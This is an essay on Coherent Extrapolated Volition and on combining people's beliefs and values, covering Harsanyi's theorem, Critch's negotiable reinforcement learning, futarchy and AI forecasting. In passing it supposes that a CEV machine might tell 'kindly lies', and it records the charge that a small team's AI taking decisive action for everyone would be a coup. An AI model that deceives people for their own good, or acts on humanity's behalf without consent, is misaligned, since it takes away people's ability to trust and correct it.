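Watching what a simulated person decides partly answers Wei Dai's objection that nobody can separate beliefs from values by watching behaviour. The 2004 paper describes the ideal calculation as inserting new knowledge into your mind, having you think for a year, and seeing what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The machine doesn't have to separate a simulated Fred's beliefs from his utilities if it teaches him by showing him evidence, but it does if it writes the facts directly into his head, because it has to identify what to overwrite. Relying on the simulated person's decisions also brings back Loeb's objection to Brandt, that information can change a desire without giving any reason to change it.

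### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admits that they are makeshift. One of them, spread, is unpredictability. For example, your volition about bananas has spread if the machine can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow.

Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would reject a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Fred's wish for the diamond would be muddled if he refused to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, yet was indignant when he found box A empty.

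Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance result once you heard the explanation. You would accept a medium-distance result only after a long education and a lot of argument, but it would then seem obvious. You couldn't understand a long-distance result at all, so it wouldn't annoy you. For Fred, box B is a short-distance result, and rejecting the murder is a medium-distance one.

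Suppose Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we ask what he would write if he had to program the AI himself. He would need years of study, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Yet he would already object to a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. It is often much easier to predict what people want to avoid than what they want to happen.

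Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky makes it easier for extrapolated people to stop something than to start it. If there are a thousand possible futures, vetoing one leaves 999 open, so a mistaken veto usually does little harm, while steering humanity into a single future closes the other 999. The machine therefore needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to aim for one. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagines that our very distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That chance probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it doesn't justify making people today fill their lives with cheesecake.

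This rule works well for cheesecake, but it depends on what counts as leaving things alone. Yudkowsky mentions ageing as a rule of nature he would like to change. Preventing one death from old age looks like a veto, but doing so for everyone would transform the world more than most positive steps.

If spread and muddle are too great, the machine must leave the problem open instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that "humanity doesn't want anything in this sense" may be the true answer, and says that programmers must not force a different one. Before the procedure gives up, he would let it extrapolate to different distances and try the steps in two different orders. If the programmers dislike the result, he thinks they might fairly try three versions in all, but not sixteen. Arbital warns that if they try a dozen, the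 version that finally passes is likely to be the first whose remaining flaws nobody can see, rather than one without flaws.

### From Fred to humanity

The 2004 proposal would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, about six billion people at the time. To explain why, Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and honestly fear making a mistake. He asks what advice he and the terrorists would give each other, knowing that neither side would accept "adopt my values". He concludes that each would tell the other to look beyond its present opinions and include the whole world.

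Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. It isn't a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose each wish's weight is its strength (0 to 10) times its clarity (0 to 1). If 60 people in every hundred have a wish of strength 2 and clarity 0.3, their total weight is 36. If ten others oppose them with strength 8 and clarity 0.9, the opposing total is 72. The ten prevail, provided that someone can measure strength on the same scale for everyone.

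Arbital applies this to animals. In a world with a superintelligence, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group who strongly opposed doing so should be able to prevent it. The page suggests a model in which each side has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues it cares about most.

The same feature can help people with terrible wishes. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page crediting Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the original version of this model, under which each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If negotiations fail, the others face a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, for an average of −0.01. They would do slightly better to give control of everything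 to the 1% in return for a promise not to create hell, an outcome worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to carry out CEV.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people's extrapolated wishes might cohere. He hoped that many disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning and impulses that people would rather not have, so that the first three conditions would reduce them. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. But hatreds don't always cancel out, since two large groups may both hate a small one.

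Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that a population is easier to predict than a person. If a million people each have an independent 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, nobody can say who will want one, but the total will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 300,000. He imagines a machine that is 99% confident that 78% to 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposal. But the banana calculation works only because the million people choose independently. In an extrapolated humanity that had "grown up farther together", one persuasive speaker could move everyone in the same direction, and the errors would no longer cancel out.

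### Minorities and the power to change the rules

Two days after finishing the main text, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused the procedure that starts the process with the world that people might choose to live in. He left the original rules in the paper and added a correction. CEV was only meant to determine what people wanted to run next, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all. He now saw the rules about coherence and influence as optional features of a pleasant future, because a procedure that always required compromise would make it almost impossible to abandon compromise. He thought a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite everything.

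This makes it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but it also weakens the protection that a determined 10% seemed to have. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to allow people to create conscious beings and torture them. A reader, Christian Rovner, found this disturbing and asked why the procedure didn't rule it out. Yudkowsky replied that if the programmers wrote in a list of rights, they would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. This would let the programmers refuse to go ahead without letting them adjust the result to suit themselves.

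One could avoid majority rule by giving each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky objected that this can't be the starting point, because people who begin with a collective procedure can decide to switch to an individual one, but if they begin with separate wishes, nobody has the authority to change how those wishes interact. This doesn't show that the majority would ever choose to give up its power. Yudkowsky also worried that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating its wishes could produce something its parents would find horrifying.

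The Arbital page's plan goes further than the Last Judge. The machine first works out the CEV of everyone on Earth, then the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions. It uses the contributors' CEV only to approve or reject the first result. If the result is rejected, the machine recalculates everyone's CEV without the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes if they had unchecked power. It then checks the new result against the contributors' CEV and shuts down if that is rejected too. Anyone who objects that their own ruthless side was excluded has a weak case, because that side would have excluded everyone else.

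This is a sensible precaution against a horrible result, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier principle that the programmers deserve no more votes than anyone else. A commenter on the page also doubted that counting living people equally is the obvious starting point. The rich might want weight in proportion to current influence, traditionalists might want the dead to count, and people with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weighting would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems a poor way to avoid conflict with them.

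Arbital also says that only people who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated goal should try CEV, and that it should not be the goal of the first advanced AI. The first should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and everyone could agree in advance to use the second for CEV. Even phrases like "know more" are so complicated that an AI pursuing CEV would first have to learn what people mean by their instructions.

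### Politics and the order of the steps

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the plan neglected politics. He read Yudkowsky as advising people to ignore political disputes over AI. He argued that if the extrapolation failed and the machine shut itself down as planned, somebody else would build a superintelligence by another method. He also expected the US government to take over any small group that came close to success. In 1977, the government had threatened a professor, George Davida, with prison if he continued or published his work on an encryption device, for which he had filed a patent application.

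Arbital answers that rivals may find it easier to agree on a method than on a result. Suppose two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might agree on the rules it should use to weigh the evidence. Similarly, Alice can't easily persuade three strangers that the machine should follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, so extrapolating everyone's wishes is a natural compromise. This explains why reasonable people might accept CEV before anyone knows the outcome. It doesn't address a government that doesn't want to compromise, or a rival who builds something else after CEV shuts down.

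Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky wanted to calculate a "final" human volition in advance, and preferred an ongoing interaction between the superintelligence and humanity. That objection is unfair to the 2004 paper, in which Yudkowsky treats CEV as a beginning and expects people to take over by direct vote once they are wise enough. But Hibbard's alternative would let living people object as they went along, while Yudkowsky's machine would at first rely on predicting their objections.

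A later forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that the two halves of the proposal work against each other. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, and their ideologies reveal little about whether they are rude or kind. They differ more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine redesigning the universe, since one person may find another's paradise hellish. Asking people what they wish they were like brings out these grand ideals, so further extrapolation reduces agreement. The post recommends finding what people have in common before extrapolating.

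One reply was that the machine should give a simulated person its own concrete expectations about the world, then see what they would choose in situations they could actually live through. It shouldn't extrapolate people's slogans, for example by telling a simulated fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and recording the angry response. Another commenter thought that people who learned more would compromise more, as history suggests they have, so extrapolation would make agreement easier.

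Neither side has any extrapolated people to examine, but finding common ground first and extrapolating first would fail in different ways. If everyone in a society accepts slavery, finding common ground first would make slavery part of the starting point. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation partly to catch practices that seem normal now and will horrify our descendants. Extrapolating first avoids that problem but risks giving people ideals that nobody else can live with.

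### Will people's wishes converge?

Hibbard also thought convergence was unlikely. He pointed out that a prediction gives a range of possible futures, that a single volition may not fit them all, and that even the laws of physics are unsettled. The last reason is weak, because a revision to physics is unlikely to change people's minds about being killed.

Arbital argues that agreement matters on some questions but not others. If extrapolated people all want to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the pizza. An extrapolation that found no agreement even about the machine would probably have been done badly. It is also possible to help people whose preferences are inconsistent. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those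 choices, but you can still offer all three toppings, let the person choose, and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

That is a good answer if CEV is only for emergencies, as Yudkowsky suggests in places. It is less reassuring to anyone who hopes agreement will lead to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, assume that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. If there is an objectively correct morality, it may be too strange to motivate anyone. If there isn't, people who start with different values are unlikely to converge on the specific ones such a future requires.

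Moorhouse and MacAskill still see hope for a great future because people can aim for rare outcomes, just as they designed aircraft even though few arrangements of metal can fly. They think partial agreement combined with trade is more plausible than full convergence. A minority that cares strongly about doing good could bargain with people who mainly want other things. But some people could extort others by threatening to destroy what they value, which could cancel or reverse the gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill are discussing what people will actually do, while CEV concerns what people would wish after idealisation. But if idealised people also disagree, CEV will need a way for them to bargain, and Cederborg's example shows how bad the result could be.

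### Who decides what counts as better?

Even if everyone's wishes did converge, someone has to choose the conditions for extrapolating them. We could use the conditions Fred favours now, but he may be undecided or have chosen badly. We could instead use the conditions he would favour if he were wiser, but then we need to know what would make him wiser. The improved Fred's approval of the process that produced him isn't enough, because many people who have gone through a cult's training approve of the training too.

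Yudkowsky acknowledges in the 2004 paper that using a wiser self's judgement to define "wiser" would be circular. You can instead ask what your present self would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the resulting self, and repeat as the selves grow more distant from your present one. This gives the calculation a starting point, so it is no longer strictly circular, but it doesn't show that the starting point is right. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting points might lead to different selves, each of which approves of itself.

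The answer could also depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose Fred reads a book in praise of family loyalty, then a book about the duty to help strangers, and decides to send his savings to his brother. If he had read them in the opposite order, he would have given the money to a famine charity. Both versions of Fred know the same facts, so we can't use "full information" to decide which is the real one. Yudkowsky would call this spread and keep both options open, which is reasonable for a machine that can wait, but Fred still has to decide what to do with his savings.

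Extrapolation is also a poor guide for Fred if he uses it to avoid making up his mind. Suppose he wonders whether to forgive his brother for an old betrayal, and decides to do whatever a fully informed Fred would do. The fully informed Fred knows all the facts about the betrayal, but if he also asks what a fully informed Fred would do, neither of them ever decides. At some point one of them has to choose without deferring to an idealised self, and in choosing he partly settles what kind of person he will be. If today's Fred heard that his idealised self would never forgive anyone, he could take this as a reason to distrust the idealisation and forgive his brother anyway.

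One can accept all this and still find extrapolation useful. If nearly every plausible version of a better-informed Fred would be appalled by a plan, he has good reason to drop it, even if those versions agree on little else. Yudkowsky's preference for vetoes fits this. He also shared the worry about passivity, and thought a CEV that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them because they might stop inventing their own philosophies. If they asked their volition what to do instead, extrapolating their thinking would show only that they ask their volition. His solution was for the machine to give emergency help and keep quiet, and he said he had no obligation to change his own opinions to match its results.

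### CEV in 2026

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, offer a more modest alternative to CEV. They agree with Yudkowsky that an AI should not simply copy the preferences people reveal, because people tend to reward flattery and agreement. But they propose a minimum standard instead of waiting for the whole problem of extrapolation to be solved. Under this standard, an AI should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, it can adapt to people's different values.

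Kazeev and Phan point out that CEV already includes accuracy and competence, in the phrases "knew more" and "thought faster", and that developers can test for both today. They also recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is close to belief correction. They do not propose predicting what people would want if they had better characters. They disagree with Yudkowsky most sharply over honesty. If a CEV machine concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some kindly lies, it would tell them, while an AI that met Kazeev and Phan's standard would not. They defend the standard by saying that each part of it can be checked against something other than popular approval. For example, one can compare an AI's statements with what it represents as true. That comparison can show whether the AI lied, but not whether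 people who had thought carefully about lying would want it never to lie.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They don't want it to impose one idealised picture of the good life, since what makes a life go well varies between cultures and individuals. They want many centres of oversight, with individuals and communities deciding for themselves what their AI should aim at. Some people might ask for a system that just follows instructions, and others for one that helps them live up to their long-term goals. The second choice resembles the 2004 proposal's appeal to "the people we wished we were", except that the person agrees to it in advance and can say what they wish. This avoids a lot of guesswork, but it doesn't settle what to do when one community's goals harm another.

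In an October 2026 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that Yudkowsky had never properly considered humanity's consent. In her view, he wanted his team at MIRI to build an AI and use it to take decisive action on everyone's behalf, which would have amounted to a coup. The host, Shapira, replied that CEV already includes consent, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced.

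Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives each of them some support. In support of Shapira's view, he requires the machine to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions oppose the whole idea. In support of Elmore's, he acknowledges that the programmers are themselves making a decision when they hand the decision to humanity. He also thinks ordinary people should behave differently from the machine. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's decision should stand, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He exempts the machine because its powers are so much greater. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him.

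That is a strong reason not to build a machine that grants every wish, but it doesn't justify letting a small group start one without asking people. Predicted consent can't replace asking at that stage, because the machine has to be running before it can predict whether people would have agreed to it.

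## Two duellists: one set of probabilities for many people

Asking people first is not a complete safeguard either, because they can all agree to a plan for reasons that contradict each other. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which means death, at −5. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects

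0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

from the duel. That is better than 0, so they both want to fight.

They can't both be right about the odds, because only one of them will win. Suppose a bystander thinks the first man will win with probability p, and corrects both men's beliefs to match. The first man's expected utility becomes p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, and the second man's becomes (1 − p) − 5p, or 1 − 6p. These always add up to −4, and at even odds each is −2. The first man should fight only if p is above five-sixths, and the second only if it is below one-sixth. So the bystander can be sure that at least one of them is making a mistake by his own standards, without knowing which is the better shot.

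Economists call agreement of this kind spurious unanimity, a term from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published in 2016. The men disagree about which outcome is better and about which is more likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Similarly, in politics, everyone in a town might vote for a bypass, the shopkeepers because they expect it to bring in visitors and the pensioners because they expect it to keep visitors away. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

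### Harsanyi's theorem and what breaks it

Harsanyi published his theorem about adding up utilities in 1955. It assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, as people do when they consider tickets in the same fair lottery. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does society, meaning whoever chooses on everyone's behalf. The only other assumption is that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's own:

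U₀(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

give or take a constant that affects no choices.

To see why, we can describe each lottery by the list of everyone's expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must give them the same score. Society's score therefore depends only on the list. Tossing a coin to decide between two lotteries averages their lists, and it also averages society's scores for them. A score that always follows averages like this must be a weighted sum of the utilities on the list. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though Harsanyi gave further conditions under which they are all positive.

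When people disagree about the odds, each person i has a credence function Pᵢ as well as a utility function Uᵢ. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that, in general, society can't have its own P₀ and U₀ and still side with its members whenever they all prefer the same thing, unless it makes one person a dictator.

If society gives the two duellists equal weight, it values either man's death at 1 − 5 = −4 and a cancelled duel at 0. It would therefore oppose the duel whatever it believed about who would win, even though both men prefer to fight. It would approve only if it put more than five-sixths of the weight on one man's utilities and was more than five-sixths sure that he would win. If society copied the first man's credences and utilities, it would never oppose anything both men wanted, but it would give the second man's wishes no weight.

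Howard Raiffa had described a similar reversal in 1968, as Gilboa and colleagues note. Every expert on a panel may prefer option a to option b, while their average utilities and average probabilities, used together, favour b. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

### Respecting agreement only where people agree on the odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep Harsanyi's condition but apply it only to options whose odds nobody disputes, such as bets on a coin that everyone thinks is fair. If all the members of society are indifferent between two options of this kind, society must be indifferent as well. The duel no longer causes trouble because the men dispute its odds. Gilboa and colleagues prove that society meets this weaker condition exactly when

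U₀ = Σ wᵢUᵢ and P₀ = Σ vᵢPᵢ

where the weights vᵢ add up to 1. Society adds up utilities in one calculation and averages probabilities in another.

The second formula is surprising because the condition doesn't mention disputed events. The proof starts with an event E that everyone gives an even chance. Each person is indifferent between winning a prize if E happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give E an even chance. This, together with the assumption that events can be divided as finely as anyone likes, implies that society's credence in every event is a weighted average of its members' credences.

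The weights given to people's probabilities need not match the weights given to their utilities. Suppose a hydrologist thinks a village has a 30% chance of flooding and a farmer thinks it has a 5% chance. The village council could give the hydrologist's credence a weight of 0.9 and the farmer's 0.1, which puts the chance of a flood at 27.5%, and still count their interests equally when deciding whether to build a dam. This is belief correction for a group, since the farmer's utilities keep their full weight while his forecast has little effect. However, the theorem doesn't tell the council how to choose the 0.9.

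The rule also can't correct an error that everyone shares, because it combines only what people already believe. If the hydrologist and the farmer both put the chance of a flood at 5%, any average of their credences is 5%, even if the river records support 30%.

A related weakness appears when people agree only because each of them lacks some information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Pivato, and points out that the repaired condition still requires society to share their view. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and Anna sees only the first while Ben sees only the second. Each thinks there is an even chance that the coins match, so society must assign the same probability, although Anna and Ben could find out for certain by talking to each other.

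Other economists have set a different condition for respecting unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a principle that Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016, under which society respects a unanimous preference if people want the same outcomes, even when they disagree about the odds. Unlike the duellists, two doctors meet this condition if they both want a patient to live and both recommend surgery, even if they estimate the risk differently. Averaging the doctors' probabilities can't overturn their advice. Because they have the same utilities, the expected utility of surgery is the average of the expected utilities that the two doctors calculated.

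Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, assume that beliefs can be wrong but tastes can't. They count a deal as an improvement only if everyone wants it and some single set of probabilities would make it attractive to all of them. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance of a fire is 2%, an insurer thinks it is 1%, and they agree on a premium of $3,000 for a $200,000 house. At a shared 1%, the insurer expects to pay out $2,000 and make a profit, and a homeowner who dreads losing the house is still glad to pay, so the policy counts as an improvement. The duel does not, because no single p is both above five-sixths and below one-sixth.

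### Letting each side keep its own beliefs

All these repairs let society overrule people on a subject where they may feel entitled to their own opinion. The duellists might ask whose credence P₀ is, and why it should count for more than theirs. In practice, people who aren't bound to accept society's probabilities can also refuse to take part.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers two countries, or two people, who might build a machine together to act for both of them. If either side dislikes the terms, it can build its own machine instead. Critch therefore looks for agreements that are Pareto optimal when each side judges by its own credences, meaning that no change would make one side expect more without making the other expect less.

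An agreement of this kind must maximise w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights, where E₁ is an expectation calculated with the first party's credences and E₂ with the second's. Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe. So once the machine has observed o, it should choose the action with the highest value of

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁|o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂|o].

Each party's weight has been multiplied by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. This calculation resembles the ordinary rule for updating credences, but here it shifts influence between parties.

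In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could agree to halve the cake, which is worth 20 to each. But they both prefer a deal in which Alice gets it all if it looks red and Bob gets it all if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

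If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A robot that kept the weights equal would always halve the cake, and Critch proves that under any fixed weights, at least one of the two people expects less than they would from the bet. Milder disagreements have less effect at first. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, so they would rather share. But the shifts build up over time, and if five independent events all occur, each of which Alice thought 60% likely and Bob 40%, weights that started equal shift to about 7.6 to 1 in her favour.

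This deal is a gentler version of the duel. Under any shared probability of red, Alice and Bob's expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, while sharing the cake gives 40, so no single probability makes the bet better than half a cake for both of them. The bet therefore fails the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed. But Critch's theorem implies that two parties who bargain well and judge by their own beliefs will accept bets like this.

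Whether they should be allowed to bet depends on what could be lost and who would lose it. Losing a slice of cake for being wrong is reasonable. Critch also imagines that Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure they won't. If the two start with equal weights and the Horsemen don't appear, Bob's weight becomes eight times Alice's. If Alice were a country, people who had never made the prediction would lose most of their influence over a powerful machine because their government had made it. Being good at forecasting also doesn't show that Bob has better goals.

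Critch acknowledges that the theorem has limits. It assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should change her mind or bargain for the information before betting against him. People may also misreport their beliefs to get better terms. And ignoring one side completely is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem can't show what a fair agreement would be. When both sides have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's. A machine that corrected everyone's beliefs before looking for coherence among their wishes, as CEV would, could therefore keep the weights fixed.

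### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has a different way of choosing one set of probabilities for a whole country, which he calls futarchy. In the system *Futarchy* describes, voters supply the utilities by electing representatives, who define a measure of national welfare that officials can calculate after the fact. The probabilities come from a market where speculators bet on which policies will raise that measure. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare.

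The market produces its estimates through bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. Suppose officials will score national welfare from 0 to 100 in five years' time, and a contract pays one dollar per point. Traders buy and sell the contract in two markets, one that counts only if parliament passes a new tax and one that counts only if it doesn't. If the price is $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, the tax passes. Traders in the second market then get their money back, and contracts in the first pay out after five years.

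Hanson argues for this system on the grounds that governments often adopt policies that informed people already know are bad. Putting experts in charge wouldn't help for long, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Markets give people who know little a reason not to bet, and those who don't realise how little they know lose their money. Hanson points out that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

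A market price is roughly an average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by how much money they stake. This provides a way to choose the weights, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler left open. Good forecasters get richer and gain more influence over the probabilities, but unlike the winners of Critch's bets, they still have only one vote each on the goals.

Voting on values does not fully separate them from forecasts. Hanson thinks gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output, may be good enough as a measure of welfare. But people who vote for GDP because they expect it to make them happy are making a forecast, much as Fred was when he asked for box A, and no trader can profit by correcting it. Hanson suggests adding happiness, health, leisure, inequality and the environment to the measure, which would reduce this problem but lead to arguments about how much each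 should count.

### What a conditional price measures

A more technical objection is that the market's conditional probabilities may not measure the effects of a choice. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a forum post from 2015, was an early general statement of this objection. In its election example, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is two in seven whether one makes Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush president, but the probability given that Clinton wins differs from the probability given that Bush wins. Someone who read these conditional probabilities as effects would wrongly think the choice of president mattered.

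In 2025, the blogger Dynomight revived the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose Tesla's board is considering whether to fire Elon Musk, and any replacement would raise the share price by 5%. Traders have also heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin Musk and would wreck the company to do it. To add numbers, suppose the shares are worth $100 if Musk stays and the chair is harmless, a hostile chair would halve their value, and only a hostile chair would fire him. The price is then $52.50 conditional on the board firing Musk and $100 conditional on it keeping him. The traders have made no mistake, but a board that treated the difference as the effect of firing Musk would keep the worse chief executive.

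Dynomight argues, using two coins, that the problem would remain even if the market made the decision and the chair's motives were therefore irrelevant. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market, and the coin with the higher final price is flipped. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and contracts on the other are refunded. A is the better coin on present information, but traders who expect to learn B's nature before the flip will pay more for B, because if it turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and they'll get their money back.

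Changing the payouts can't fix this in general. If a low price always cancels the bets, two people who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases face the same gains and losses, so they will bid the same amount. Dynomight used this to prove that no payout rule that always cancels bets at low prices can make traders always bid what they believe.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, actually ran the coin market, and revealed what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B quickly rose to about 90%, though everyone knew its chance of landing heads was 59%.

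Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that it would be a mistake to base a decision on a naive reading of that price. He replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price but before somebody makes the decision. In Bailey's market the final prices were accurate, because by then everyone knew what B was. Following them would work well, giving a total chance of heads of about 84%. Of that, 59 percentage points come from a good B, and the rest come from switching to A when B is bad.

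Dynomight then proposed a harder version. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market ends at once and a one-in-thirty chance that B's nature is revealed. The market is therefore as likely to end before the revelation as after it, and a contract on B should trade at about 74 cents. Even a contract on a trick coin with only an even chance of being the good kind would trade at about 67 cents, so if the market ended early, someone would flip that coin instead of A, the better one.

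Hanson's remedies are to announce the timing of a decision just before making it, to let people with inside information trade, and, when the right time to decide is uncertain, to run a fresh market at each step with "wait" as one of the options. Making some decisions at random also works, because a random choice can't reveal anything about the person who makes it. These remedies seem adequate for a scheduled decision with few secrets, but they are harder to apply in an emergency. Random decisions also require a government to occasionally adopt a policy it expects to be bad, and if only bets on those random decisions count, traders seldom earn anything from their research.

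A commenter on Dynomight's post offered a partial defence. Traders overpay for an unlikely option because they expect a refund, but they have less reason to expect one as their own bids make the option likely to win. Prices might therefore identify the best option even if they are wrong about how good the others are. That would be enough for choosing between policies, but the example with a random closing date suggests that prices won't always identify the best option.

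### Trials up to 2026

Manifold also hosted a friendlier test. In each round of a rock-paper-scissors match, a user called Tumbles locked in a move, and traders then bet on which reply would help Manifold win the match. Manifold played the move with the highest price and won 4–3. Someone picking moves at random would have won about half such matches, so the result is weak evidence, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* more or less acknowledges. The article also casts doubt on the claim that markets resist manipulation, and notes that when a savings account pays 4%, few people will tie up money for years in a bet that may be called off.

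The trials with real money have mostly involved DAOs, organisations run partly by blockchain software whose members hold tradable tokens. The best-known platform, MetaDAO, started in November 2023. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* (2026) explains that each proposal opens two markets in the organisation's token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. The software carries out the proposal if the price is higher in the market for it passing. Some of these decisions have gone against the founders' wishes, including orders to pay out an organisation's funds. The sums were small at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million in trades after MetaDAO released its second version in May 2024. By October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026), decision markets governed $50.5 million across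 22 DAOs.

These organisations have tried only the betting half of Hanson's plan. Token holders don't vote on values, because success is measured by the token's price, which nearly all of them want to rise. The markets also have some human supervision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* shows that MetaDAO has a similar check, in which any three of six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal.

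### Machines that forecast

If both duellists trusted the same forecaster, they would not need averages or markets. If they heard that the odds were even, each would expect −2 from the duel and go home. Until recently, the best forecasts came from small teams of experienced people, who were slow and expensive, but AI systems now forecast almost as well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so it matters a great deal whose probabilities go into an average. Hindustan Times'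 *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time.

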